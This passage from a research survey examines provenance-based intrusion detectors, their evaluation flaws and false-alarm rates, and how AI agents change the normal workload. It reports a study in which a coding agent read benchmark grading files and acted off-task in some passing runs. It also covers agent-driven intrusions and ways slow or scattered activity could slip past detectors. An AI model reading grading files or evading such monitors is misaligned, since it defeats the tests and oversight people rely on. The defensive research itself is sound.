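Milajerdi and colleagues tested HOLMES on nine attack scenarios and then ran it live for two weeks. They report high precision (few false alarms) and high recall (few missed attacks), with a clear gap between the scores of attacks and harmless activity. HOLMES extracted 86 suspicious steps from five days of logs containing about 3 million events. They chose the score threshold using recordings they already had, so the live run was the fairer test.

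### Searching for an attack from a report

When a security company publishes an account of an attack, other organisations want to know whether they were attacked in the same way. *POIROT* (2019) presents a tool for checking this. The analyst draws a small query graph of the reported steps, and the tool looks for a part of the provenance graph that fits it, a task known as graph alignment. A query for the config.pdf attack might contain an outside address, a downloaded document, a script, a shell, a private key and a second outside address. It would describe these by type, since their names will differ between victims.

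The developers tested POIROT on DARPA's exercises, on attacks from public incident reports and on attack-free activity by ordinary users. It found attacks within a few minutes in graphs with millions of nodes, and outperformed the hunting tools they compared it with.

A few minutes is fast for an investigation but slow for stopping an attack in progress. *MARLIN* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2024) describes a system, Marlin, that does the alignment as events arrive. Each query has one or more seeds, which are nodes or edges where a match can begin. When an event matches a seed, Marlin creates a tag that holds the query, the last node matched, the path since then and a score for how much of the query has been matched. The tag travels along the edges as in SLEUTH, and Marlin raises an alarm when the score reaches a threshold. Marlin handles each event once and does not have to keep the whole graph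 in memory.

Marlin can tolerate some gaps in the record because it needs only a partial match. If the query for config.pdf had six edges and the threshold were 80%, losing the event in which the shell reads the key would still leave five of the six edges matched, or 83%. Losing the event in which code-proc writes the script would be worse, because the tag could not propagate any further.

Li and colleagues tested Marlin with 12 query graphs on 694 hours of recordings from two public collections, one of them from DARPA's Engagement 3. Marlin found 120 matches belonging to 31 attacks, with one false positive and nothing missed. It also caught three attacks altered to evade detection. The perfect recall is less impressive because six of the queries described complete attack scenarios. The test did not measure how Marlin performs on attacks that fit none of its queries.

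The paper gives Marlin's speed as 137,000 events a second in two places and 13,700 in a third. Using the higher figure, Li and colleagues estimate that one personal computer could monitor about 6,000 machines. This implies around 2 million events per machine per day, but Milajerdi and colleagues say a single machine can produce tens of millions. At 20 million a day, the same computer could monitor about 600 machines at the higher speed, or 60 at the lower.

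Marlin saves memory by deleting tags after a certain time or number of steps. Li and colleagues criticise earlier systems for similar limits, which an attacker can exploit by waiting or by adding harmless steps to the chain.

### When the pattern is new

The main objection to all these systems is that someone has to describe the attack in advance. A new kind of attack won't match any query graph, and an intruder who knows the rules can try to avoid them.

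Milajerdi and colleagues reply that attackers' goals and stages change much less than their tools. They surveyed about 300 reports on long-running intrusions and found that the attackers wanted either to steal confidential information or to damage important systems, and mostly went through the same stages. For example, an intruder on Linux had to keep access after a restart, and could choose among 11 catalogued ways to do so. The stages also depend on one another, as when an attacker has to find data before sending it out, so a path in the graph should connect them.

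This is a good argument for rules about stages, but a weaker one for POIROT's queries, which describe particular attacks. The survey could only include intrusions that someone had noticed and written up, so it may underrepresent those that looked different. General rules can also cause false alarms, because the more ways of stealing a file a rule covers, the more ordinary file transfers it matches. Detectors that learn a machine's normal behaviour need no description of the attack, but they raise false alarms too.

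The argument also covers only attacks that start from outside, as both SLEUTH and HOLMES assume. On a machine that runs an AI agent, the agent's instructions arrive from the model provider's server, and HOLMES treats a read from any address not on its trusted list as a mild form of initial compromise. If the server is not on the list, HOLMES will register the first stage of an attack at the start of every agent session. If the server is on the list and the theft of a key originates with the model, there may be no initial compromise, in which case the rules for reconnaissance and theft will not match.

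### Whether agent-driven intrusions follow the same stages

The evidence so far suggests that the stages of an attack stay the same when a person uses an AI agent to break into someone else's network. The most direct account is Dekel and Fakterman's *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (2026), from Unit 42, the research team of the security vendor Palo Alto Networks. They tracked campaigns in which attackers used agents with standard tools to break into several kinds of system. Palo Alto Networks sells products that defend against such attacks, so it benefits if the threat appears serious.

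Faisal (2026), in *Hackers' AI Agents Ran Real Break-Ins at Machine Speed*, a news report on the research, reports more than ten campaigns between July and September 2026. In each, the attackers first gained remote control of a vulnerable web application. A person set the objective, and the agent handled the reconnaissance, the theft of passwords and other credentials, the search for higher privileges and the movement to other machines. These steps correspond closely to HOLMES's stages, and the takeover of a web server is the kind of initial compromise its rules are meant to detect. HOLMES should therefore give such an intrusion a high score, although this is an inference from the stages, not a test result.

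Unit 42's September case supports the same conclusion. In *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack*, Cruz, Bareil and colleagues (2026) describe an attacker whose agents breached a company's network within hours. According to Unit 42, the operation stood out for its efficiency and needed no previously unknown flaw.

But agents can find new flaws. Help Net Security's *Open-source AI pentesting framework Cairn keeps turning up in real-world attacks* (2026) describes Amazon's investigation of attacks on East Asian universities. At one university, the agents failed for nearly a day and tried over 30,000 username and password combinations before they discovered an unknown flaw in a medical imaging program and used it to take control of the server. A query graph based on an earlier report would probably have missed the entry. Rules about stages would have had a better chance, because a server program that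 writes an unexpected file and then starts a shell looks much the same whichever flaw the attacker used.

The agents' speed is new. Faisal gives the median gap between commands as 23.9 seconds under human control and 1.4 seconds under agent control. At that pace, an agent could issue about 130 commands during a three-minute search of the graph, which strengthens the case for systems like SLEUTH and Marlin that work on live data. The agents also wrote new scripts as they went, so defenders had few fixed file names or signatures to look for. Some of the activity took place in cloud services, outside the local graph.

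The attacks reported so far may also be easier to recognise than future ones. Amazon learned of the university attacks from a control panel that the operator had left open to the internet. Unit 42 uncovered another operation because the attacker's agent had misconfigured a file server, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese hacker used DeepSeek to launch autonomous cyberattacks on vulnerable servers* (2026). None of that operation's autonomous attacks succeeded, but three of its manual ones did. Operators who avoid such mistakes are less likely to appear in these reports. Google's researchers, whose findings TechRadar covers in *Google claims it has seen the first fully autonomous cyberattack*, say that current agent frameworks "trade stealth for velocity" and expect them to become stealthier. A slower agent could still go through every stage of an attack while outlasting Marlin's tags,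 or while spreading its work across unrelated programs until the path factor exceeded HOLMES's limit.

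## Detecting departures from learned normal behaviour

Some detectors learn only from recordings of harmless activity and flag whatever departs from it, so in principle they can catch an attack that nobody has seen before. In papers published before 2025, such detectors often had near-perfect scores on DARPA's recordings. When later studies reran them with stricter counting, most either flagged very few of the nodes involved in an attack or flagged thousands of harmless nodes along with them.

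### How Kairos scores an event

Kairos (Cheng, Lv and colleagues, 2024), for example, handles events in order and predicts the type of each one from the two entities involved and their history. A poor prediction suggests that the event is unlike those in the training data.

1. Kairos turns each node's path or network address into a list of 16 numbers. For /home/admin/clean, it combines codes for /home, /home/admin and the full path, so files in the same folder get similar numbers.
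2. It gives each node a state, a list of 100 numbers that summarises the node's history. The state starts at zero, and a small neural network updates it after every event involving the node.
3. When an event links two nodes, a graph neural network (a model that combines information from neighbouring nodes) takes their states, a sample of their neighbours and the times of earlier events. A second network then computes a probability for each of nine event types, such as read, write or send.
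4. The event's anomaly score is the prediction error, −ln p, where p is the probability given to the type that actually occurred.
5. For every 15-minute window, Kairos marks suspicious nodes. These are nodes that rarely appear in normal activity and took part in an event whose error was more than 1.5 standard deviations above the window's average.
6. It puts windows that share a suspicious node into the same queue. A window's score is the average of its high errors, and a queue's score is the product of its windows' scores. Kairos raises an alarm if the product exceeds a limit set on harmless recordings.
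7. It merges repeated events in the queue, keeps those with high errors, and divides them into densely connected groups. Each group becomes a small summary graph for an analyst to read.

The error is 0.11 if the model gave a probability of 0.9 to the type that occurred, and 4.6 if it gave 0.01. A single window whose high errors average 3 gets a score of 3, and four such windows linked together get 3⁴ = 81. Multiplying the averages helps catch intruders who act over several days, but harmless activity that is new to the machine can also build up a high score. In one Android recording, all the false alarms came from screencap, a program absent from the training data.

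Cheng and colleagues retrained Kairos on the falsely flagged windows from the first day of that recording, and the two false alarms on the later day disappeared. However, if an analyst mistakes an attack for a false alarm and retrains the model on it, the model will learn to treat the attack as normal.

The paper's main example comes from Engagement 3, on a Linux machine monitored by a recorder named THEIA. An intruder took over Firefox, installed several programs, and days later scanned the network for other machines. About 3,100 of the 32.4 million events belonged to the attack. Kairos reduced them to a summary graph of 20 nodes and about 30 edges. The graph left out Firefox's connections to two malicious addresses, because browsers contact outside addresses all the time and the model predicted those events well.

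The config.pdf attack could escape detection because of the same weakness. Kairos measures how surprising an event's type is given the two entities involved, not how surprising it is that they interact. For e7, the model would have to predict what dump-proc does with id_rsa. Programs mostly read private keys, so the model might confidently predict a read even if no script had accessed the key before. Kairos would flag e7 only if the unfamiliar pair made the prediction less certain. This is an inference from the design, as Cheng and colleagues did not test such a case.

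### Scoring graphs, nodes or edges

Detectors differ in what they score, which affects both the mistakes they make and how much work they leave for an analyst.

| Detector | What it scores | How it finds anomalies | What an analyst receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNICORN (2020) | Graph | Compares a compact summary of the graph so far with summaries of normal activity | An alarm for the whole graph |
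| MAGIC (2024) | Node | Compares a node's attributes and surroundings with normal ones | A list of nodes |
| FLASH (2024) | Node | Predicts the type of each node | A list of nodes |
| Kairos (2024) | Edge | Predicts the type of each event from the nodes' history | Time windows and summary graphs |
| ORTHRUS (2025) | Edge | Predicts the type of each event from recent activity nearby | A list of nodes and a summary graph |

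Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Nodes vs. Edges*, reran several of these systems to see where they fail. MAGIC often flagged harmless novelties, such as a file with a new path after a software update. FLASH relies on predicting types, but a process that an attacker has taken over still looks like a process, so predicting its type correctly is little evidence that it is safe. Detectors that score edges raised far fewer false alarms but missed compromised programs that performed common operations.

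### How one result gets several scores

Precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of malicious items found) depend on what counts as an item and which items count as malicious. The table shows four results for Kairos on the THEIA recording from Engagement 3.

| What counts as one item | Precision | Recall | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| A whole graph | 1.00 | 1.00 | Cheng and colleagues |
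| A node, with its neighbours also labelled malicious | 1.00 | 0.95 | Cheng and colleagues |
| A 15-minute window | 0.82 | 1.00 | Cheng and colleagues |
| A node, labelled individually | 0.09 | 0.02 | Yang and colleagues |

The last row is calculated from Yang and colleagues' counts, in which Kairos flagged 2 of 129 malicious nodes and 21 harmless ones. They ran Kairos themselves, possibly with different settings, so the method of counting may not explain the whole drop. Even so, a correct alarm for a window is a much weaker result than a correct list of nodes, since one window in this recording contained about 2.5 million events.

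Labelling can change a score just as much. Evaluations have commonly used one of three shortcuts to decide which nodes are malicious. Those of MAGIC and FLASH included every node within two steps of a known attack node, that of Kairos included every node in the same time window, and others included every node descended from the attack's starting point. For *Orthrus*, Jiang, Bilot and colleagues (2025) instead checked DARPA's written accounts against the data and labelled only the nodes involved in each attack. In the Engagement 3 recording from CADETS, a FreeBSD recorder, they found 68 malicious nodes, while the three shortcuts gave 12,852, 4,929 and 2,062 respectively.

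A detector that flags all 12,852 nodes covered by the broadest labels has 100% precision under those labels, but only 0.5% under the individual labels, which cover 68 nodes. A detector that flags exactly those 68 nodes has a perfect score under the individual labels, but appears to miss 99.5% of the attack under the broadest ones. Developers who tune a system to the broad labels therefore reward it for flagging harmless nodes.

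Narrow labels aren't always obviously right, though. In the CADETS recording from Engagement 5, attackers took over a web server, which then answered ordinary requests. Cheng and colleagues argue that alarms about the server were justified because the attackers might still have controlled it. Counting those alarms as correct raised Kairos's precision on that recording from 0.44 to 1.00. An administrator would probably want to know about the server, but would also need to know which of its later actions did harm.

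The individual labels were also incomplete. Yang and colleagues found documented attacks that the labels left out, including one that began with a phishing email, and added labels for 21 malicious nodes across three recordings. They did this before training any models, which reduces the risk that they chose labels to suit their own system.

The final choice is the score threshold for raising an alarm. ORTHRUS uses the highest score from a separate recording of normal activity, then divides the nodes above that threshold into two groups and reports the more anomalous one. In their 2026 paper on PIDSMaker, Bilot and colleagues criticise grouping methods that implicitly assume an attack is present. ORTHRUS, which comes from the same research group, seems open to this objection, because it could still report harmless nodes above the threshold on a day without an attack.

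One way to compare detectors without choosing a threshold is attack detection precision, or ADP:

ADP = ∫₀¹ D(p) dp.

Here D(p) is the share of attacks with at least one flagged node when the threshold is set to give precision p. If a recording contains one attack and the highest-scoring node belongs to it, ADP is 1, however the other malicious nodes rank. ADP is therefore good for judging whether the top of the list is worth reading, but a detector with a perfect ADP can still fail badly. In Yang and colleagues' tests on one OpTC machine, MAGIC had an ADP of 1.00 even though its actual threshold flagged about 510,000 harmless nodes. On another, Kairos had an ADP of 1.00 but flagged only 2 of at least 2,400 malicious nodes.

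### What the re-evaluations found

Jiang and colleagues developed ORTHRUS to improve the quality of attribution, that is, to reduce the effort an analyst needs to interpret an alert, trace the attack and dismiss false alarms. *Toward Practical and Usable Provenance-based Intrusion Detection Systems* (Bilot and Pasquier, 2025) summarises the evaluation, in which the researchers compared ORTHRUS with five earlier detectors on six DARPA recordings, using the individual labels and tuning every system in the same way. Without its reconstruction step, ORTHRUS found at least one node from every attack and raised fewer false alarms than the others.

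To find out whether such detectors need to be so complicated, the same group re-implemented eight published systems and tested them and many simpler variants on nine datasets from Transparent Computing and OpTC (Bilot, Jiang and colleagues, 2025, *Sometimes Simpler is Better*). The experiments took more than 453 days of computing time. The group found nine recurring problems in the systems and their evaluations. For example, developers tuned their own detector but not the ones they compared it with, and some systems learned how to represent names partly from the test data. Results also varied greatly between runs with identical settings.

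Their simple alternative, Velox, converts file paths, commands and network addresses into numbers, and a small neural network uses these to predict the type of each event. It has no graph neural network and keeps no history. On the Engagement 3 CADETS recording, Velox and ORTHRUS both had a near-perfect ADP, but Velox needed much less time and memory. Bilot and Pasquier say results on the other datasets were equivalent.

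PIDSMaker provides the code for repeating such comparisons. It divides a detector into seven stages with interchangeable parts and applies the same labels to all eight systems. It can also repeat a test with different random starting values to measure how much the results vary, which most published studies did not do. Bilot and colleagues recommend at least 100 GB of memory for running it on the smallest datasets and 500 GB for the largest.

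Yang and colleagues used the data splits from this earlier work to compare six existing systems with their own, ProvFusion, on nine datasets. ProvFusion gives each node separate scores for its attributes, its position in the graph, and the events it takes part in. It converts each score into a rank relative to normal activity. Seven rules then combine the ranks in different ways, and ProvFusion flags a node if at least four of the rules do.

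The table gives the number of attacks in which each system flagged at least one malicious node, along with the nodes it flagged in the THEIA recordings from Engagements 3 and 5.

| Detector | Attacks noticed (of 17) | Malicious nodes, Engagement 3 (of 129) | Harmless nodes, Engagement 3 | Malicious nodes, Engagement 5 (of 69) | Harmless nodes, Engagement 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kairos | 8 | 2 | 21 | 0 | 7 |
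| MAGIC | 15 | 20 | 97,300 | 61 | 737,300 |
| FLASH | 15 | 21 | 251,200 | 41 | 316,200 |
| ORTHRUS | 11 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 31 |
| Velox | 13 | 21 | 117 | 2 | 63 |
| ProvFusion | 16 | 91 | 2 | 11 | 2 |

MAGIC flagged about 40% of all nodes in the Engagement 5 recording, which makes its result in the first column look better than it is. Flagging that many nodes at random would miss an attack with ten malicious nodes only 0.6% of the time. The nodes MAGIC flagged were only about twice as likely to be malicious as nodes picked at random, and an analyst would have had to check around 12,000 of them to find each malicious one. FLASH's figure of 15 attacks is probably too high as well, because the paper credits it with several attacks in an Android recording where, according to the node counts, it flagged no nodes.

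ProvFusion did much better than the other systems, but it found only 30% of the malicious nodes (149 of 491) across the six Transparent Computing recordings. About 80% of the nodes it flagged were malicious. Its conservative rules account for some of the misses. In one Android recording, it found 6 of 49 malicious nodes and flagged 7 harmless ones. With the rules that combine pairs of scores removed, it found 44 malicious nodes but flagged 1,367 harmless ones. In the one attack it missed, one node ranked above 98% of normal activity on all three measures but fell just below the threshold.

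These results come from ProvFusion's developers, who had an interest in its success, and they conflict with the earlier findings on Velox. Yang and colleagues measured an ADP of 0.97 for Velox on the Engagement 3 CADETS recording, close to the earlier result, but only 0.01 on the one from Engagement 5. Their label corrections can't explain the low score, because they added no malicious nodes to that recording, but different settings or variation between runs might explain it. It is hard to say which detector is best until someone independent repeats both sets of tests. However, the low node counts for Kairos and the huge numbers of false alarms from MAGIC and FLASH are probably too extreme to be chance.

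The recordings themselves are also open to some doubt. Velox's developers had not expected to detect the DARPA attacks so well from names and addresses alone. Its success suggests that these attacks stand out in ways that have little to do with a chain of events, so a high score on them is weak evidence that a detector uses the graph well. Bilot and Pasquier cite research which found that the normal activity in these datasets is partly synthetic and the attacks are too conspicuous, and company machines are likely to be a harder test. Researchers have also made detectors of this type miss staged attacks, for example in *A Context is Worth a Thousand Lies* (Nasr, Rastogi and Tabiban, 2026).

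### Noticing, naming and reconstructing

A detector can detect an attack but miss most of the nodes involved, or flag most of the nodes and still not recover the chain that connects them. In the config.pdf attack, seven nodes lie on the path from the first outside address to the second. A detector that flags only dump-proc detects the attack but finds just one of the seven nodes. If it flags every node except code-proc, it finds 86% of them, but the gap splits the chain in two, and an analyst would see a suspicious download and a suspicious script with nothing to connect them.

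| Achievement | Question it answers | Measure used in these studies |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Did the detector flag anything that belongs to the attack? | Attacks with at least one flagged node, or ADP |
| Naming | Are the flagged nodes the right ones? | Precision and recall for individual nodes |
| Reconstructing | Do the reported events connect the origin to the harm? | Mostly visual comparison with DARPA's account |

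An analyst who has one correct node can trace backward and forward from it in the full graph, so a detector does not have to recover the whole chain. This works only if the record is complete and the trace does not grow too large to examine. Bilot and Pasquier argue that a practical system should keep false alarms low as long as it catches every attack, instead of trying to identify every node involved. This seems right for an organisation with good tracing tools. By this standard, ORTHRUS's four correct nodes and no false ones in the Engagement 3 THEIA recording are more useful than MAGIC's 20 correct nodes among 97,300 harmless ones, although ORTHRUS missed one of the three attacks in that recording.

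ORTHRUS can also automate some of this tracing. Starting from a flagged node, it looks for places where the attack may have entered or left the machine, scores the part of the graph between each place and the node, and reports the highest-scoring part. In its developers' tests, this found additional malicious nodes while keeping false alarms low. But a count of nodes does not show whether the reported path was complete.

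Kairos instead groups high-error events by how densely they connect. Its summary graph omits events the model predicted well, even if they are essential links in the attack. In the THEIA example, an analyst could see that Firefox had behaved strangely and follow what happened next, but would have to return to the full record to find the two malicious addresses Firefox had contacted.

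## False alarms when normal activity is varied and dense

On company machines, learned detectors have raised far more false alarms than correct ones, because harmless activity vastly outnumbers attacks and keeps changing. This is a serious problem for the fourth premise, that a detector can tell a harmful chain from harmless work. AI agents will probably make the problem worse, because their normal work is dense and varied. Nobody appears to have tested a learned provenance-based detector on machines where agents do most of the work, so the case against using one there is inferred from how these detectors fail elsewhere and how agents behave.

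### Why most alarms are wrong

Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Should We Need to Go*, installed a backdoor on a Windows machine in an isolated test environment and ran five detectors on the logs. Kairos, which flags events it predicts poorly, found 42 of the 44 malicious nodes. It also flagged 12% of the 23,573 harmless nodes, which produced 2,821 false alarms, so only about 1.5% of its alarms were correct.

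This is the base-rate problem. If π is the share of nodes that are malicious, r the share of malicious nodes the detector finds, and f the share of harmless nodes it flags, then the share of alarms that are right is

πr / (πr + (1 − π)f).

In the Windows sandbox, 0.19% of nodes were malicious (π). Kairos flagged 2,821 harmless nodes, a false positive rate (f) of 12%. For half of its alarms to be right at the same detection rate (r), it would have to flag only 42 harmless nodes, which would lower f to about 0.18%.

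The same study's Linux sandbox shows how strongly the share of correct alarms depends on π. Of its 1,830 nodes, 842 (46%) were malicious. MAGIC found only a third of these and flagged 19% of the harmless nodes, yet 60% of its alarms were correct. In the Windows sandbox, it found nearly three-quarters of the malicious nodes, but only 0.3% of its alarms were correct.

The table gives the Windows results, averaged over ten runs. NodLink, the fifth detector, scores processes instead of all nodes and looks for a small subgraph that connects the suspicious ones.

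| Detector | Malicious items found | Harmless items flagged | Share of alarms that were right | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kairos | 42 of 44 | 2,821 of 23,573 | 1.5% | 0.94 |
| MAGIC | 32 of 44 | 10,632 of 23,573 | 0.3% | 0.74 |
| FLASH | 11 of 44 | 1,123 of 23,573 | 1.0% | 0.90 |
| ORTHRUS | 1 of 44 | 3 of 23,573 | 26% | 0.97 |
| NodLink | 22 of 27 | 1,056 of 2,954 | 2.0% | 0.78 |

AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen malicious item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. It doesn't depend on the base rate, which makes it useful for comparing detectors but a poor guide to an analyst's workload. Even with ORTHRUS's high AUC of 0.97, an average of about 3% of the harmless nodes, or some 760, score higher than a given malicious one.

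These figures may somewhat understate how well the detectors can perform. Xiao and colleagues kept every system's default settings, and they had to add a threshold for individual nodes to Kairos, which normally raises alarms for linked time windows. Tuning would probably help, but Kairos's false alarms would have to fall 67-fold for even half of its alarms to be correct.

### Results on company machines

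The rest of the study uses data from customers of two security services at a large technology company. One service protects Windows machines for about 5,000 users, and the other protects Linux cloud servers for about 10,000. Training and maintaining a separate model for each machine would be expensive, so the study tests whether a model trained on one machine works on another. The table gives the mean AUC of the five detectors, calculated from their individual results.

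| Training data | Test data | Mean AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Windows sandbox | Windows sandbox | 0.87 |
| A real user's Windows machine | Windows sandbox | 0.60 |
| Linux sandbox | Windows sandbox | 0.49 |
| Linux sandbox | Linux sandbox | 0.51 |
| Windows sandbox | Linux sandbox | 0.64 |

The mean fell by 27 percentage points when the training data came from a real user, and by 38 points when they came from Linux. It rose by 14 points when the change was from Windows to Linux, so the 38-point drop is not a general loss from changing platforms, as the paper presents it. Xiao and colleagues attribute the rise to the Windows data, which were more varied and balanced than the Linux data.

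With the real user's data, Kairos's false alarms fell from 2,821 to about 1,000, but it found only 16 or 17 of the 44 malicious nodes instead of 42. This drop in detection matters most for AI agents. The sandbox's own training data covered little more than the machine starting up. A real user also downloads files and connects to other machines, as the attacker did, so the attack stood out less. Varied training data can therefore reduce false alarms by making a detector treat the attacker's methods as normal.

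The researchers also tested the detectors on two real attacks. In the first, intruders took over more than 2,000 cloud servers to mine cryptocurrency. They got into a database through a weak password, downloaded malware over the Tor anonymity network, disguised it as part of the database software, and hid their commands by encoding them as Base64 text. On one randomly chosen server, four of the five detectors had AUCs between 0.39 and 0.64. NodLink reached 0.92 because encoded commands were rare on that machine. It detected 86% of the malicious processes but also raised about 39,800 false alarms.

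In the second attack, the intruder was stealing information before any detectors were installed, so their training data included the attack. NodLink still reached an AUC of 0.94 because the attacker's activity was a small part of that data. The other detectors scored between 0.42 and 0.54. When trained on clean sandbox data instead, Kairos flagged all 16 malicious nodes but also 95% of the harmless ones, because nearly everything on the real machine was absent from its training data.

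Unfamiliar activity is much more common on real machines than in the DARPA recordings. In the Engagement 3 data, fewer than a fifth of log entries were unfamiliar for over 96% of processes. On a real machine, this was true of only about 65% of processes, and for about 20%, every entry was unfamiliar.

To measure the effect, Xiao and colleagues chose a Windows machine where new file names, command arguments and network addresses appeared every day. They trained the detectors on one day and tested them on the following week. ORTHRUS flagged less than 1% of harmless items and Kairos less than 12%, but the other three flagged over 23%. About half of the false alarms from MAGIC and FLASH came from activity that appeared only rarely in the training data. For example, one Windows service process had hosted over 2,000 different scripts for collecting hardware information. Other false alarms came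 from new activity, such as a user downloading many images during an online meeting. Familiar activity with new names and addresses also caused false alarms, mainly in NodLink.

The researchers reduced NodLink's false positive rate from about 25% to about 10% by grouping processes that used similar files, programs and addresses. They treated every group of more than 20 processes as a false alarm, assuming that activity this common is harmless. At 10%, a machine with 3,000 harmless processes would still produce 300 false alarms. Alternatively, an analyst can check one process from each group, which cuts checks by about two-thirds.

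Checking one process per group seems much safer than dismissing the large groups, because attackers repeat themselves too. In the mining attack, the malicious nodes that NodLink found came from only 112 distinct entities, which each appeared about 244 times on average. A rule that dismisses large groups might well have discarded most of that attack. Xiao and colleagues did not report how many correct detections their method removed.

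The study covers one company, which cannot share the data, so outsiders cannot repeat it. The researchers found the attacks by investigating alerts from a rule-based system, so the data probably underrepresents attacks that such rules miss. This gap affects the false alarm figures less, because they depend mostly on harmless activity.

### What counts as an alert

A much lower alert count can mean better detection or just larger alerts. In the mining attack, 41% of the nodes NodLink flagged were malicious. Counting each distinct entity only once lowers that share to 26% (112 malicious entities and 321 harmless ones). By the same count, only 1.4% of the entities Kairos flagged were malicious.

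In *DEFENDCLI*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran an existing provenance-based detector on logs from Microsoft's security operations centre and asked analysts to check the results. The counts in the paper's chart add up to 164 actionable alerts out of 2,463, or 6.7%. An alert was actionable if it showed malicious commands or connections that an analyst could verify. The paper gives the rate as 0.07%, which seems to be a misprint, since 6.7% is 0.067 as a fraction.

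Those counts were taken at six times within half an hour, and the times match a staged attack described later in the paper. If they come from that attack, 6.7% is the share during an attack, and it would be lower on an ordinary day. Wu and colleagues note that some of the remaining alerts may have reflected real anomalies rather than false alarms, without giving an analyst enough evidence of an intrusion.

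Their own system, DefendCLI, examines the commands that processes run as well as the connections between them. In three live tests on Windows machines, it found every malicious node, and between 8% and 38% of the nodes it flagged were malicious, about twice NodLink's 4% to 19%. Most of the nodes DefendCLI flagged were still harmless, and these tests also took place during attacks.

At the other extreme, *SYSARMOR*, by Li, Jin and colleagues, reports a single graph-based alert in a week of monitoring one machine at a Chinese police research institute while a red team attacked it. Fixed rules produced 38,588 alerts, or one every 16 seconds, from about 30 million audit events. The graph-based alert came from NodLink combined with a program that matches activity to known attack techniques. It began on the first day of the attack and grew over three days.

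That alert contained 201 nodes and 1,982 edges, which is still a lot for an analyst to read, but one growing graph is much easier to handle than thousands of separate alerts. One week of data from one machine is too little to estimate how often false alerts occur. If each machine produced one every ten weeks, a single machine would most likely go a week without any, but 5,000 machines would produce 500 a week.

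### Ranking alerts by rarity

Companies that can't check every alert can check the most suspicious ones first. *NODOZE* (Hassan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) cites a finding that most organisations received 17,000 alerts a week, of which more than half were false and only 4% were properly investigated. Its system, NoDoze, ranks an existing detector's alerts by how rare their history is.

1. It traces backward and forward from the alert to build a graph of what led to it and what followed.
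2. It scores each event according to how often similar events have happened anywhere in the company.
3. It spreads the scores to neighbouring events, so that a process started by a suspicious process becomes more suspicious itself.
4. It combines them into one score for the alert, and analysts can set a cutoff below which they ignore alerts.

In the paper's example, a receptionist looking for a PDF reader downloads malware, which connects to other machines in the company. The computer slows down, so a technician runs a diagnostic script on it, and the script also connects to another machine. The detector raises similar alerts for both connections. The malware came from an unfamiliar website and then started a program that encrypted files, which had never happened in the company before. The diagnostic script came from an internal software store and ran commands that technicians use all the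 time. NoDoze therefore gives the malware a much higher score.

Hassan and colleagues tested NoDoze on 364 alerts from five days at a company research laboratory. Fifty came from attacks and malware they had staged, and 314 were false. They estimate that a cutoff would remove 84% of the false alarms, leaving about 50, so around half of the remaining alerts would be real. But the staged attacks made real alerts unusually common. On the day of the receptionist example, the detector raised over 100 alerts, and only one was related to the attack. The same reduction would have left about 16 false alarms alongside the real one. An analyst could manage a list that short, which suggests that ranking is worthwhile even when most alerts remain false.

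Ranking alerts also takes time. Oliver, Batta and colleagues (2024) say in *Carbon Filter* that provenance-based triage can take over a minute per alert. At one minute each, triaging Kairos's 2,821 false alarms from a single sandbox one after another would take about 47 hours.

### Agents as the normal workload

NoDoze works because ordinary employees and technicians do similar things from day to day. But an AI agent may write a new script for each request, give it a new name, run it once and delete it. It may also start a separate process for every search, edit and test. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which an agent took 15 steps to find the invented entries in a bibliography. The agent read the file with several small programs, wrote code to query a database of publications, and tried two web search engines when the results were unclear. It then ran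 a script that failed because a software library was missing, and wrote down its answer. If the database had returned clear matches, the agent might not have contacted the search engines, and the same request would have left a different graph.

Few studies have measured how dense or variable this activity is. *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* (2026) and *AgentCgroup* (2026) examine the processor time, memory and delays of agent tasks. These measurements help with capacity planning but don't include the number of files, processes and connections a detector would have to judge. Nobody appears to have published a typical number of system events per agent task.

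The best evidence on variation comes from Bühler and colleagues, who recorded the system calls and network traffic of Codex, a command-line agent, on 77 tasks. They ran each task three times and summarised each run by the commands it executed, the files it used and the hosts it contacted. In 92.2% of comparisons, repeated runs of one task were more alike than a set that included a run of another task. This suggests that a task leaves a recognisable pattern in the system record. But repeated runs could be more alike than runs of different tasks and still each contain many events that are new to a detector. The summaries also leave out how the files and processes were connected, so they don't show whether the paths in a provenance graph would be similar.

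The study also raises doubts about what a detector should learn as normal. Among tasks where all three runs passed their tests, the agent did something unrelated to the task in 18% and read the benchmark's grading files in 7%. A company that trained a detector on its agents' successful runs could teach it to accept such behaviour, much as Xiao and colleagues' detectors learned from data that already contained the thief's activity.

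Coding agents could weaken each clue in the config.pdf example. Without agents, it might be unusual for one program to edit a script shortly after reading a download and for another to run the script minutes later, but on a machine with coding agents this could happen hundreds of times a day. If a detector uses exact names, each new script is rare and may cause a false alarm. If it replaces the names with a general description, such as "script written by an agent", sqldump.sh looks like all the others. Reading id_rsa would probably still be the most unusual event, unless agents on that machine often use the key to log in to other computers.

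Encoded commands could become a weaker clue for the same reason. NodLink detected the mining attack because Base64 was rare on the server, but it would no longer be rare if an agent regularly encoded files to pass them between programs.

A company could reduce the density by giving many short-lived processes a single node. When Xiao and colleagues identified network connections by destination address alone, without the port number, their number of nodes fell from 24,623 to 4,463. MAGIC's AUC varied from 0.53 to 0.81 depending on how they assigned identifiers. Merging every shell an agent starts into one node would make the graph smaller but bring back dependency explosion.

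### A hypothetical calculation for 30,000 agents

Anthropic reported about 30,000 concurrent agents in September 2026. Suppose a company runs that many, each agent completes ten tasks a day, and three of the resulting 300,000 daily runs are harmful. Suppose also that the detector raises at most one alarm per run and catches all three harmful runs. All of these values except the number of agents are assumptions chosen to show the scale of the problem.

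| Share of harmless runs flagged | False alarms per day | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 18,000 | 0.02% |
| 1% | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 300 | 1% |
| 0.01% | 30 | 9% |

A security team could probably check 33 alarms a day, so a false positive rate of 0.01% might be good enough even though most alarms would be false. Showing that a detector is this accurate is difficult. Bühler and colleagues tested a set of fixed rules on 50 harmless runs and had no false alarms, but a detector with a true rate of 6% would still get that result about 5% of the time. To rule out a rate above 0.01% with the same confidence, they would need about 30,000 harmless runs without a false alarm.

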